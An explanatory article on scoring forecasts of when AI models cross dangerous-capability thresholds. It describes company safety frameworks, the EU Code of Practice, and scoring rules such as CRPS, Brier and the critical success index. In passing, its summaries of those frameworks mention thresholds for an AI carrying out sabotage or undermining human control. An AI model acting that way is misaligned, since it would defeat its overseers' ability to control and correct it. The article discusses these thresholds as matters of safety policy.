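# Scoring forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities by the decisions they trigger

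## Capability thresholds and the forecasts made about them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer describes in advance, along with the stronger safeguards it will put in place when one of its models reaches that level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, similarly defines thresholds as levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". The abilities include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and doing AI research without people. Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. A crossing occurs when a model reaches a threshold.

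When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may have to delay its release, restrict who can use it, pause training, or strengthen the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Companies, regulators and outside forecasters therefore try to predict when the next crossing will come, and some of them act on the prediction. These predictions are hard to grade because a forecast with a small error can prompt a worse decision than one with a large error. A forecaster can be 20 points off on a test score and still prompt the right decision, while another who is 2 points off prompts the wrong one because the threshold lies between the forecast and the result.

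### What a crossing triggers

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous cybersecurity ability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), named after the first model that the company placed at Critical, gives the wording for that level. A model reaches it if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

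High is a lower threshold than Critical. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* paraphrases it as the ability to enable working zero-day exploits or to assist stealthy intrusions into companies' networks. A model at High may therefore produce a zero-day exploit, while a model at Critical could do so more broadly and independently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the requirement also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

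Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of these weapons. It meets the second if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make new kinds. A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

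The remaining threshold, automated research, is the only one defined with numbers. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so the gains compound. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

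For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry standard if other developers do not. For known weapons, it plans to maintain at least its current protections, which include classifiers (models that screen for dangerous requests), controls on which users get exemptions, and security measures. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development inside the company, and published risk reports that at least one outside party reviews.

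That trigger is softer than Anthropic's original one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic introduced the split between company plans and industry recommendations in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that pausing alone could give the lead to developers with weaker protections.

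Google DeepMind's models fall under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are the Critical Capability Levels. This version added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches either kind, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and a governance body must accept that assessment before Google releases the model externally. For a Critical level, the assessment must include a safety case, which is a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe.

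Google also recommends a level of security for the weights at each Critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to reach that level, it recommends "2+", slightly above level 2. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to comparable models. Google was still using the scheme in the autumn, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed that model against both sets of levels.

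### The capability threshold and the cut-off

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but in medicine and statistics "threshold" often means the probability at which someone acts. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy once the chance of cancer passes 10%. The two meanings are easy to confuse, so a clearer name for this probability is the cut-off. In capability forecasting, the cut-off is how likely it has to look that a model will cross a capability threshold before the decision-maker acts.

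Suppose a developer puts a 30% chance on its next model reaching High in cybersecurity. With a cut-off of 20%, it starts building safeguards now. With a cut-off of 40%, it waits, even though the forecast and the definition of High are the same. If the model reaches High after the developer waited, the forecast was too low to trigger action, and this counts as a miss. If the developer acts and the model falls short of High, this counts as a false alarm.

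Neither Anthropic nor Google attaches a probability to its thresholds, but their wording implies very different cut-offs. Google's Tracked level for misalignment begins when Google "cannot rule out" that a model significantly undermines human control. OpenAI used the same phrase in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) when it began tightening controls on Astra. Read literally, that is a low cut-off, since nobody can rule out an event with a 5% chance. Anthropic instead refers to determining that a model meets the threshold for automated research, which suggests a probability well above 50%. But one way to reach that determination is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of progress, so a confident enough forecast would itself count as crossing the threshold. That would make it hard to score the forecast against the event.

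Google uses "threshold" in a third sense. Its "alert thresholds", based on test results and expert judgement, are meant to flag a Critical level before a model can reach it unnoticed between two full assessments. In practice, an alert threshold serves as a cut-off applied to test results instead of a probability. Google can move it if progress speeds up and the safety margin starts to look thin.

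Scoring a forecast requires a resolution, which is a decision about what happened. For the thresholds above, the developer makes that decision about its own model, and the evidence can be close to the line. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

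### Why developers need forecasts

Companies need to forecast when a model will cross a capability threshold because, if they waited to test the finished model, they would not have time to build the safeguards in the week between a worrying result and the launch. The protections that Anthropic planned for its next thresholds, published in October 2024, included classifiers that analyse prompts and answers in real time, a slower second layer of monitoring, a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, hardware from vetted manufacturers, and regular sweeps of the premises for intruders.

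A forecast gives a developer lead time, which is the time to prepare between a warning and the crossing of a threshold. OpenAI's public warnings show how short this can be. In June 2025 the company warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

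That article covered a second warning, issued in December 2025, about cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The public therefore got roughly one month's notice in biology and two in cybersecurity, though OpenAI's staff presumably started work earlier.

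Anthropic once tried to build the lead time into its tests. Its early policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that the tests gave warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. In the October 2024 post, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

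### The forms a forecast takes

Forecasts of threshold crossings take several forms, and the form limits how a decision-maker can use the forecast and how anyone can score it. The examples in the table are invented. The last three express the same belief, held on 1 January, about when a developer's models will cross a threshold.

| Form | Example | What the decision-maker still needs |
|---|---|---|
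| Benchmark score | The next model will score 85% on a hacking test | The score at which a model has crossed the threshold |
| Probability of a crossing by a date | 35% by 30 June | The probability for every other date |
| Date | Mid-August | How sure the forecaster is |
| Full distribution | 10% in the first quarter, 25% in the second, 30% in the third, 15% in the fourth, 20% later or never | A cut-off |

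The other two forecasts can be calculated from the distribution. Adding up the first two quarters gives 10 + 25 = 35%, the probability of a crossing by the end of June. The median, the date by which a crossing is as likely as not, is when the running total reaches 50%. Reaching 50% takes another 15 of the third quarter's 30 points, so if the chance is spread evenly over the quarter, the median falls in the middle of August. The distribution can't be recovered from the median date alone.

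The loss can change a developer's decision. Suppose the safeguards take three months to build, and the developer can either start on 1 January or reconsider on 1 April. The safeguards would be ready by April if it starts in January, and by July if it starts in April. The choice therefore affects whether they are ready for a crossing in the second quarter, which has a probability of 25%, so a developer with a cut-off of 20% should start in January. Given only the date, mid-August, the same developer would think the crossing was more than seven months away and wait until April.

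A forecast of a benchmark score is further from the decision than other forms of forecast, because it also requires a way to infer from the score whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened real-world systems, whereas capture-the-flag targets are built to be broken into. A forecaster could therefore predict the score exactly without knowing whether a model that reaches it has crossed the threshold. The advantage of benchmark scores is that there are many of them and they resolve quickly and at little expense.

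OpenAI's warning of December 2025 fits none of the four rows because it gave no predicted score, probability or date. It is closer to the announcement of a decision. An outsider can infer from it only that the company's private estimate had passed whatever cut-off it was using.

### The forecasting duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a companion Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign voluntarily. The part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far (Measure 1.1(2)(c)). A risk tier is the Code's counterpart of a capability threshold.

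The tier a developer has to forecast depends on what its models have already reached. A developer whose best model is at High in cybersecurity has to forecast Critical, and a developer that has not reached any tier has to forecast its first. If we read the duty as applying separately to each kind of risk, a company in OpenAI's position after Astra has no cybersecurity tier left to forecast until it defines a new one, because Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale.

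The Commission discussed these estimates with signatories on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of the Code's Signatory Taskforce. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes them as central to the discussion. The options under consideration included pooled forecasts, which combine several forecasters' estimates into one. A developer has a commercial interest in the forecast of its own crossing, and including other forecasters can dilute the influence of that interest. But the forecasters must all answer the same question. OpenAI's Critical level and Google's Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks have different definitions, and "our highest tier so far" refers to a different event at every company. The Commission would first have to define a shared tier, or else ask outsiders to forecast each company's tiers separately. Those outsiders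 would lack the knowledge of training plans that makes the company's own estimate useful.

The next Taskforce meeting, on 17 July, focused on other parts of the Code, including the monitoring of models after release and transparency about web crawling, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can presumably now ask to see a signatory's estimate and later compare it with what happened.

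A forecast can be compared with the outcome in three ways. The first is to measure how far the forecast was from the outcome, in test points, months or probability. The second is to count only the forecasts that fell on the wrong side of the threshold, as misses or false alarms. The third is to add up the losses from decisions based on the forecast and compare them with the losses from the best decisions available.

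## Scoring by distance from the outcome

If a forecaster predicts that a model will score 68 on a hacking test and it scores 72, the absolute error is 4 points and the squared error is 16. Averaged over several forecasts, the two measures can rank forecasters differently, because squaring gives large errors more weight. A forecaster who is 10 points off once and exactly right three times has a mean absolute error of 2.5 and a mean squared error of 25. Another who is 4 points off all four times has a higher mean absolute error, 4, but a lower mean squared error, 16.

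The choice of measure also affects what a forecaster should predict. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that forecasters minimise their expected absolute error by giving the median of their probability distribution, and their expected squared error by giving the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 60% chance of scoring 60 and a 40% chance of scoring 90, depending on whether a new training method works. The median is 60 and the mean is 72. If the capability threshold is 70, the forecaster should predict a score below it when judged by absolute error and above it when judged by squared error. A developer who uses that threshold needs to know that there is a 40% chance of crossing it, and neither forecast includes that probability.

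### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures distance for a forecast that gives a probability to every possible result. At each level on the scale, take the forecast probability that the result will be at or below that level. Compare it with 1 if the result was at or below the level, and with 0 if it was higher. Then square the gap and add up the squares over all levels:

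$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here y is the result, F(x) is the forecast probability of a result at or below x, and the term in bold is 1 when y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, as with the other two measures.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a score of 60, 50% to 68 and 25% to 76, and the model scores 72. The forecast and the outcome differ only between 60 and 76:

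| Levels | Forecast probability of a result at or below | Outcome | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 68 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 68 to 72 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 72 to 76 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |

The CRPS is the total, 3 points. A forecaster who said only 68 would have put all the probability there, so the gap would be 1 between 68 and 72 and 0 everywhere else. That gives 1 × 4, or 4 points, which is the absolute error. The CRPS of any point forecast is its distance from the result, so forecasters who give a single number can be compared with those who give a full distribution.

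The first forecaster did better by allowing for a higher score. If the model had scored exactly 68, the spread-out forecast would have received a penalty of 1 point and the single-number forecast would have received none.

Each squared gap in the table is the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the result will be at or below that level. CRPS therefore includes the Brier score at the capability threshold, as well as the scores at every other level.

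### Why the score should be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is strictly proper if every report other than Q has a higher expected penalty. CRPS and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

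Scoring forecasts by the plain gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, can reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a crossing is 30% and reports p. The expected penalty is 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p, which equals 0.3 + 0.4p, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0%. A developer with a cut-off of 20% would have acted on the honest 30%, but it receives 0% and does nothing. Squaring the gap removes this incentive, because the expected penalty is then lowest when the forecaster reports 30%.

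A proper rule also loses this protection if people score only the cases with dramatic outcomes. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who made the best possible predictions and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each one. Over all cases, the best forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist looked better. Reviewers who examine forecasts only after a model has crossed a threshold would make the same mistake and favour whoever had always predicted a crossing.

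Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so choosing between these rules requires a criterion other than propriety.

### The case for measuring distance

Scoring by distance uses all the information in each outcome. Scores of 71 and 99 both cross a threshold of 70, but a forecaster who expected 73 did much better if the score was 71. The extra information is useful when there are only a few models to forecast.

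Scoring by distance also works before any model has crossed the threshold. Until then, someone who always predicts that the next model will fall short has a perfect record if forecasts are scored only as right or wrong, even if they know nothing about the models. The distances between forecasts and outcomes can already distinguish that person from a forecaster who is following the trend closely.

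Finally, the score stays the same if a company moves its threshold. The absolute error of a point forecast is the size of the range of thresholds that would have put the forecast on the wrong side. A forecast of 68 for a model that scores 72 is on the wrong side of any threshold between those numbers, a range of 4 points. Minimising this error is sensible for someone who does not know where a regulator or company will set its threshold, or who has to serve several companies with different thresholds.

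### A smaller error and a worse decision

A developer usually knows its own threshold. In the following example, the developer prepares safeguards whenever the forecast is at least 70.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Times on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 | 66 | 72 | 90 | | | |
| Forecaster A | 42 | 72 | 68 | 88 | 3.5 | 15 | 2 |
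| Forecaster B | 25 | 58 | 80 | 75 | 11.5 | 144.5 | 0 |

Forecaster A is more than three times as accurate by absolute error and almost ten times as accurate by squared error. But A's forecasts lead to a false alarm on Model 2 and a miss on Model 3, while B's lead to the right decision every time. B's 15-point errors on Models 1 and 4 don't change the decisions because those models are so far from the threshold.

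Four forecasts are too few to show that B is the better adviser. If the threshold had been 60, A would have been right all four times and B would have been wrong about Model 2. Over many models with results spread evenly across the scale, A's smaller errors would usually lead to fewer mistakes. The example puts A at a disadvantage because two of the four results are within 4 points of the actual threshold. But that may not be unusual in practice, since developers most need a forecast when a model might be close to a threshold.

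Scoring by average distance has hidden such differences in weather forecasting. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. Mean squared error showed no significant difference, but a version weighted towards extreme temperatures showed that the meteorologists predicted those better.

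### When more capable models get worse scores

The choice of score can change whether more capable AI systems appear to forecast better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

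Their main test used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers let computer players play until turn 60, then gave the language models a written report on the game and asked about its state up to 210 turns later. The questions came in pairs. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a companion paper on the benchmark, gives the example of how many cities the Komi civilisation will have at turn 240, and whether it will have more than 25. To forecast the number, each model gave five quantiles, which are the values it estimated the result had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The researchers calculated CRPS from these quantiles and scored the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score.

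The more capable models did better on CRPS at 30 turns ahead (correlation +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (−0.42), although the 95% confidence interval for the latter ran from −0.72 to −0.02. They did better on the yes-or-no questions (+0.45).

The difference between the two types of question does not explain the reversal. Merrill and colleagues also calculated the probability that each quantile forecast gave to a result above the median outcome, for four quantities that often fall during a game. On these same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 for the Brier score and −0.51 for CRPS.

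They then looked for the cause in artificial data. They generated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down, and showed the models 60 days of the rising numbers without labels. For comparison, they made series that rose in a straight line before a similar drop. They also tested historical data, again without labels:

| Series | Rank correlation between capability and CRPS performance |
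|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles cases in US states, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

The reversal appeared when growth was faster than linear and then ended in a sudden drop. The straight-line series show that a sudden drop alone is not enough to cause it. Influenza fits this account, because even its most explosive historical outbreaks were much milder than the worst measles outbreaks.

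A capability index also reflects differences between companies and training methods, so the researchers compared two sizes of one model, Llama 3.1, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On forecasts of artificial epidemics 210 days ahead, this training made CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never made CRPS that much worse on the straight-line series at the same distance.

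Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. The COVID-19 correlation rose to +0.39, but the hyperinflation correlation did not change, even though models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about those episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, noted that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

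### How the upper tail causes the reversal

The more capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it further, which raised their 90% quantile but left the 10% quantile roughly unchanged. When the growth ended, the 90% quantile was far above the result. In the FreeCiv quantities that often fall, the correlation for the 90% quantile's part of CRPS went from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210.

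A Brier score at one level does not depend on how far above that level a forecast goes. CRPS does, because it adds up the Brier scores across all levels. Suppose a civilisation ends with 300 gold, and two models both gave a 90% chance to exactly that amount. One put the remaining 10% on 2,000 gold and the other put it on 20,000. Both gave a 10% chance to more than 500 gold, so both have a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. Each model has the same score at every level between 300 and its higher value, so the first model's CRPS is 0.01 × 1,700 = 17 and the second's is 0.01 × 19,700 = 197.

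In the measles results, the more capable models did worse on CRPS but had better Brier scores at all nine levels that Merrill and colleagues checked. These Brier scores were for forecasts 16 weeks ahead, and the levels ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all levels, so most of the extra error probably came from levels above the 90th percentile, which few outbreaks reached.

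A few huge overshoots can also dominate an average. In the same measles test, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each averaged more than 100,000. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* argues for transforming forecasts and results before scoring them, partly because CRPS otherwise gives most weight to the largest numbers. One such transformation is taking logarithms, which gives a tenfold overshoot the same penalty whether the result was 200 or 2,000. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) uses this method to limit the effect of extreme forecasts during exponential growth. Merrill and colleagues scored the measles forecasts in raw case numbers, and taking logarithms might have weakened the reversal they found.

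The models' upper quantiles were not generally too high. Results should fall below a 90% quantile 90% of the time, but only 61% did for the FreeCiv quantities prone to decline, at the longest distance, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better at judging how often high results would occur, but their overshoots hurt their scores more.

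### What this means for forecasts of AI capabilities

AI capabilities may grow quickly, like the epidemics, but they won't necessarily collapse afterwards. Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth that continued. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because those trends had already broken, and measles outbreaks always peak and decline. Their results therefore do not show that more capable models would be worse at forecasting AI progress. If growth continues, a high upper quantile may be correct, and a forecaster who lowers it to guard against a bad CRPS could cause a miss.

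A larger version of the benchmark gives some support to that concern. In a November paper also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, many of them newer, and replayed each game 1,000 times to find the range of possible outcomes. This time, more capable models did better on CRPS in FreeCiv at every distance, with an overall correlation of +0.59. For yes-or-no questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the correlation was only +0.18, and its confidence interval included zero. The models and questions had both changed, so the comparison does not show why the results differed, but most of the quantities in the new test grew strongly after turn 60. The models still underestimated how high these quantities could go. At 150 turns ahead, results exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time, rather than the expected 25% or less.

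On a test scored from 0 to 100, a forecast can't be more than 100 points off, so a few overshoots can't dominate the average as they did with measles. They could if the forecast quantity had no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

Even then, a large overshoot may not change the decision. A developer that gives a model a 10% chance of crossing a threshold has the same reason to prepare whether that 10% lies just above the threshold or a hundred times higher. CRPS scores these two forecasts very differently. The difference matters more when the size of the response depends on the size of the outcome, as when a hospital decides how many beds it will need in an epidemic.

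## Scoring by which side of the threshold the forecast fell on

Capability thresholds usually trigger an all-or-nothing response, so a model that barely crosses one needs the same safeguards as a model far beyond it. The developer therefore mainly needs to know which side of the threshold the model will fall on. Besides misses and false alarms, a forecast can lead to a hit, when the developer acts and the model crosses the threshold, or a correct negative, when the developer does not act and the model falls short. In the earlier four-model example, Forecaster A had one of each result, while Forecaster B had two hits and two correct negatives.

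A larger invented example is more useful for comparing measures. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 probabilities, each for one model and one capability threshold:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 |

This forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that crossings happen as often as the probabilities imply. With a cut-off of 10%, the developer acts on the 40 forecasts of 20% or 60%, which gives this two-by-two table:

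| | Crossing | No crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | 12 hits | 28 false alarms | 40 |
| Did not act | 3 misses | 57 correct negatives | 60 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Raising the cut-off to 50% changes the counts to 6 hits, 4 false alarms, 9 misses and 81 correct negatives, although the forecasts are the same. The usual measures all come from these four counts. The last two columns show the scores for always acting and never acting, whatever the forecast.

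| Measure | Formula | Cut-off 10% | Cut-off 50% | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all forecasts | 69% | 87% | 15% | 85% |
| Hit rate, or probability of detection | hits / (hits + misses) | 80% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 70% | 40% | 85% | 0/0 |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28% | 32% | 15% | 0% |

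The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, defines as the share of non-events for which a warning was issued. At the 10% cut-off, 70% of the warnings were false alarms, but the false alarm rate was only 33% (28 of the 85 non-crossings).

### How forecasters can game the counts

A forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by always warning of a crossing, and a false alarm ratio close to zero by warning only when a crossing is almost certain. Never warning makes the ratio undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0.

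Reporting both measures together makes this harder, but Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) show in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* that setting targets for them creates a new problem. Their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, aims each year for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% for its fire weather warnings in each region. An idealised forecaster does well to start the year by warning when the probability is above roughly 30%. Later in the year, the best strategy depends on the number of hits, misses and false alarms so far.

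Suppose that by October a forecaster working to the same target has 8 hits, 1 miss and 6 false alarms. The hit rate is 89%, well above the 70% target, but the false alarm ratio is 43%. One more hit would bring the ratio down to 40%, and the forecaster could then miss two more events without dropping below a 70% hit rate. After one more false alarm, though, the forecaster would need three more hits to bring the ratio down to 40% or below. The safest way to meet the target is therefore to warn only when an event is nearly certain, even if the danger is as great in November as it was in March.

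Taggart and colleagues add that very accurate forecasters have little reason to improve, because they will probably meet the target under a wide range of warning strategies. Regions where events are rarer need better forecasts to meet it. If a regulator set such a target for AI developers, it would therefore be hardest to meet for those whose models rarely cross a threshold.

The critical success index leaves out correct negatives, so a long run of uneventful cases cannot inflate it. Its weakness is that the best cut-off depends on the forecaster's own record. Let h be the hits so far and D the total of hits, misses and false alarms, and suppose the next model has a probability p of crossing. If the forecaster warns, D rises by 1 whatever happens, and h rises by 1 if the model crosses. If the forecaster stays silent, a crossing adds 1 to D and a non-crossing changes nothing. The expected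 values of the index are:

$$\text{warn: } \frac{h+p}{D+1} \qquad\qquad \text{stay silent: } p\,\frac{h}{D+1} + (1-p)\,\frac{h}{D}$$

Warning gives the higher value when p is greater than h/(D + h). A forecaster with an index of 20% should therefore warn above a probability of about 17%, and one with an index of 80% should warn only above about 44%. The harm a crossing would do does not affect either threshold. Forecasts made further ahead tend to be less skilful, so the index encourages forecasters to issue early warnings at lower confidence. Taggart and colleagues think a public service may instead want higher confidence for early warnings, so that it has fewer to retract.

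Peirce's skill score instead subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate. Always warning and never warning both score 0. In the example, the 10% cut-off scores 0.47 and the 50% cut-off scores 0.35, the opposite of their ranking under the critical success index. Each hit adds 1 divided by the number of crossings, and each false alarm subtracts 1 divided by the number of non-crossings, so warning raises the expected score whenever the probability of crossing is above the base rate. If only 1% of models cross, a forecaster maximizing this score should warn even when the probability is 2%. Taggart and colleagues object that the large number of false alarms could erode public trust.

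### Accuracy when crossings are rare

In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. He reported accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6% for the first three months, depending on the period and district. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives his full table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
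| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate overall, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Three critical papers appeared within six months, according to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996).

Someone who never warns is right about every non-event, so a forecaster is more accurate than that only if they have more hits than false alarms. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, but he warned of more than half the tornadoes at a time when the alternative was no warning at all. In the example of 100 forecasts, the 10% cut-off also produces more false alarms than hits, so it is less accurate than never acting, although it catches 12 of the 15 crossings.

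Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, since each lowers it by 1 divided by the number of forecasts. If the two errors were equally bad, a developer should act only when a crossing is more likely than not. Few people who issue warnings believe they are. The army general in charge of Finley's work ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887, and NOAA, the US weather agency, quotes the belief that the harm of a prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself". Safety frameworks for AI rest on something closer to the opposite view, that a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

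Accuracy is nevertheless the standard measure in much of machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a general machine-learning conference, 55.8% of papers with yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, as did 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

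At CHIL, a health conference, only 33.6% of papers reported accuracy, while 78.8% reported AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every probability in the example would leave the AUC-ROC unchanged, but a developer who acts only on forecasts above 10% would no longer act on any forecast that was originally 20%, because it would now be exactly 10%.

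The researchers confirmed the pattern with a stronger model and checked a handful of papers by hand. They counted which measures appeared, so the survey cannot show how often relying on accuracy led to the wrong conclusion. In some of those papers, the two kinds of error may have been about equally harmful.

### The Brier score at one threshold

The Brier score uses the probability itself, so nobody has to choose a cut-off before calculating it. For a forecast probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise, the score is (p − o)². A forecast of 20% gets 0.04 if the model falls short and 0.64 if it crosses. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is:

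$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term depends only on what the forecaster believes. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score.

The forecaster in the example has an average Brier score of 0.1005. Someone who always gave the base rate of 15% would score 0.1275, and someone who always said 0% would score 0.15. These comparisons matter because, as JWGFVR notes, good Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. If only 1.5% of models crossed the threshold, a forecaster who always said 0% would score 0.015 without knowing anything. The Brier skill score corrects for this by measuring the fractional improvement over the base-rate forecast, which here is 1 − 0.1005/0.1275, or 21%.

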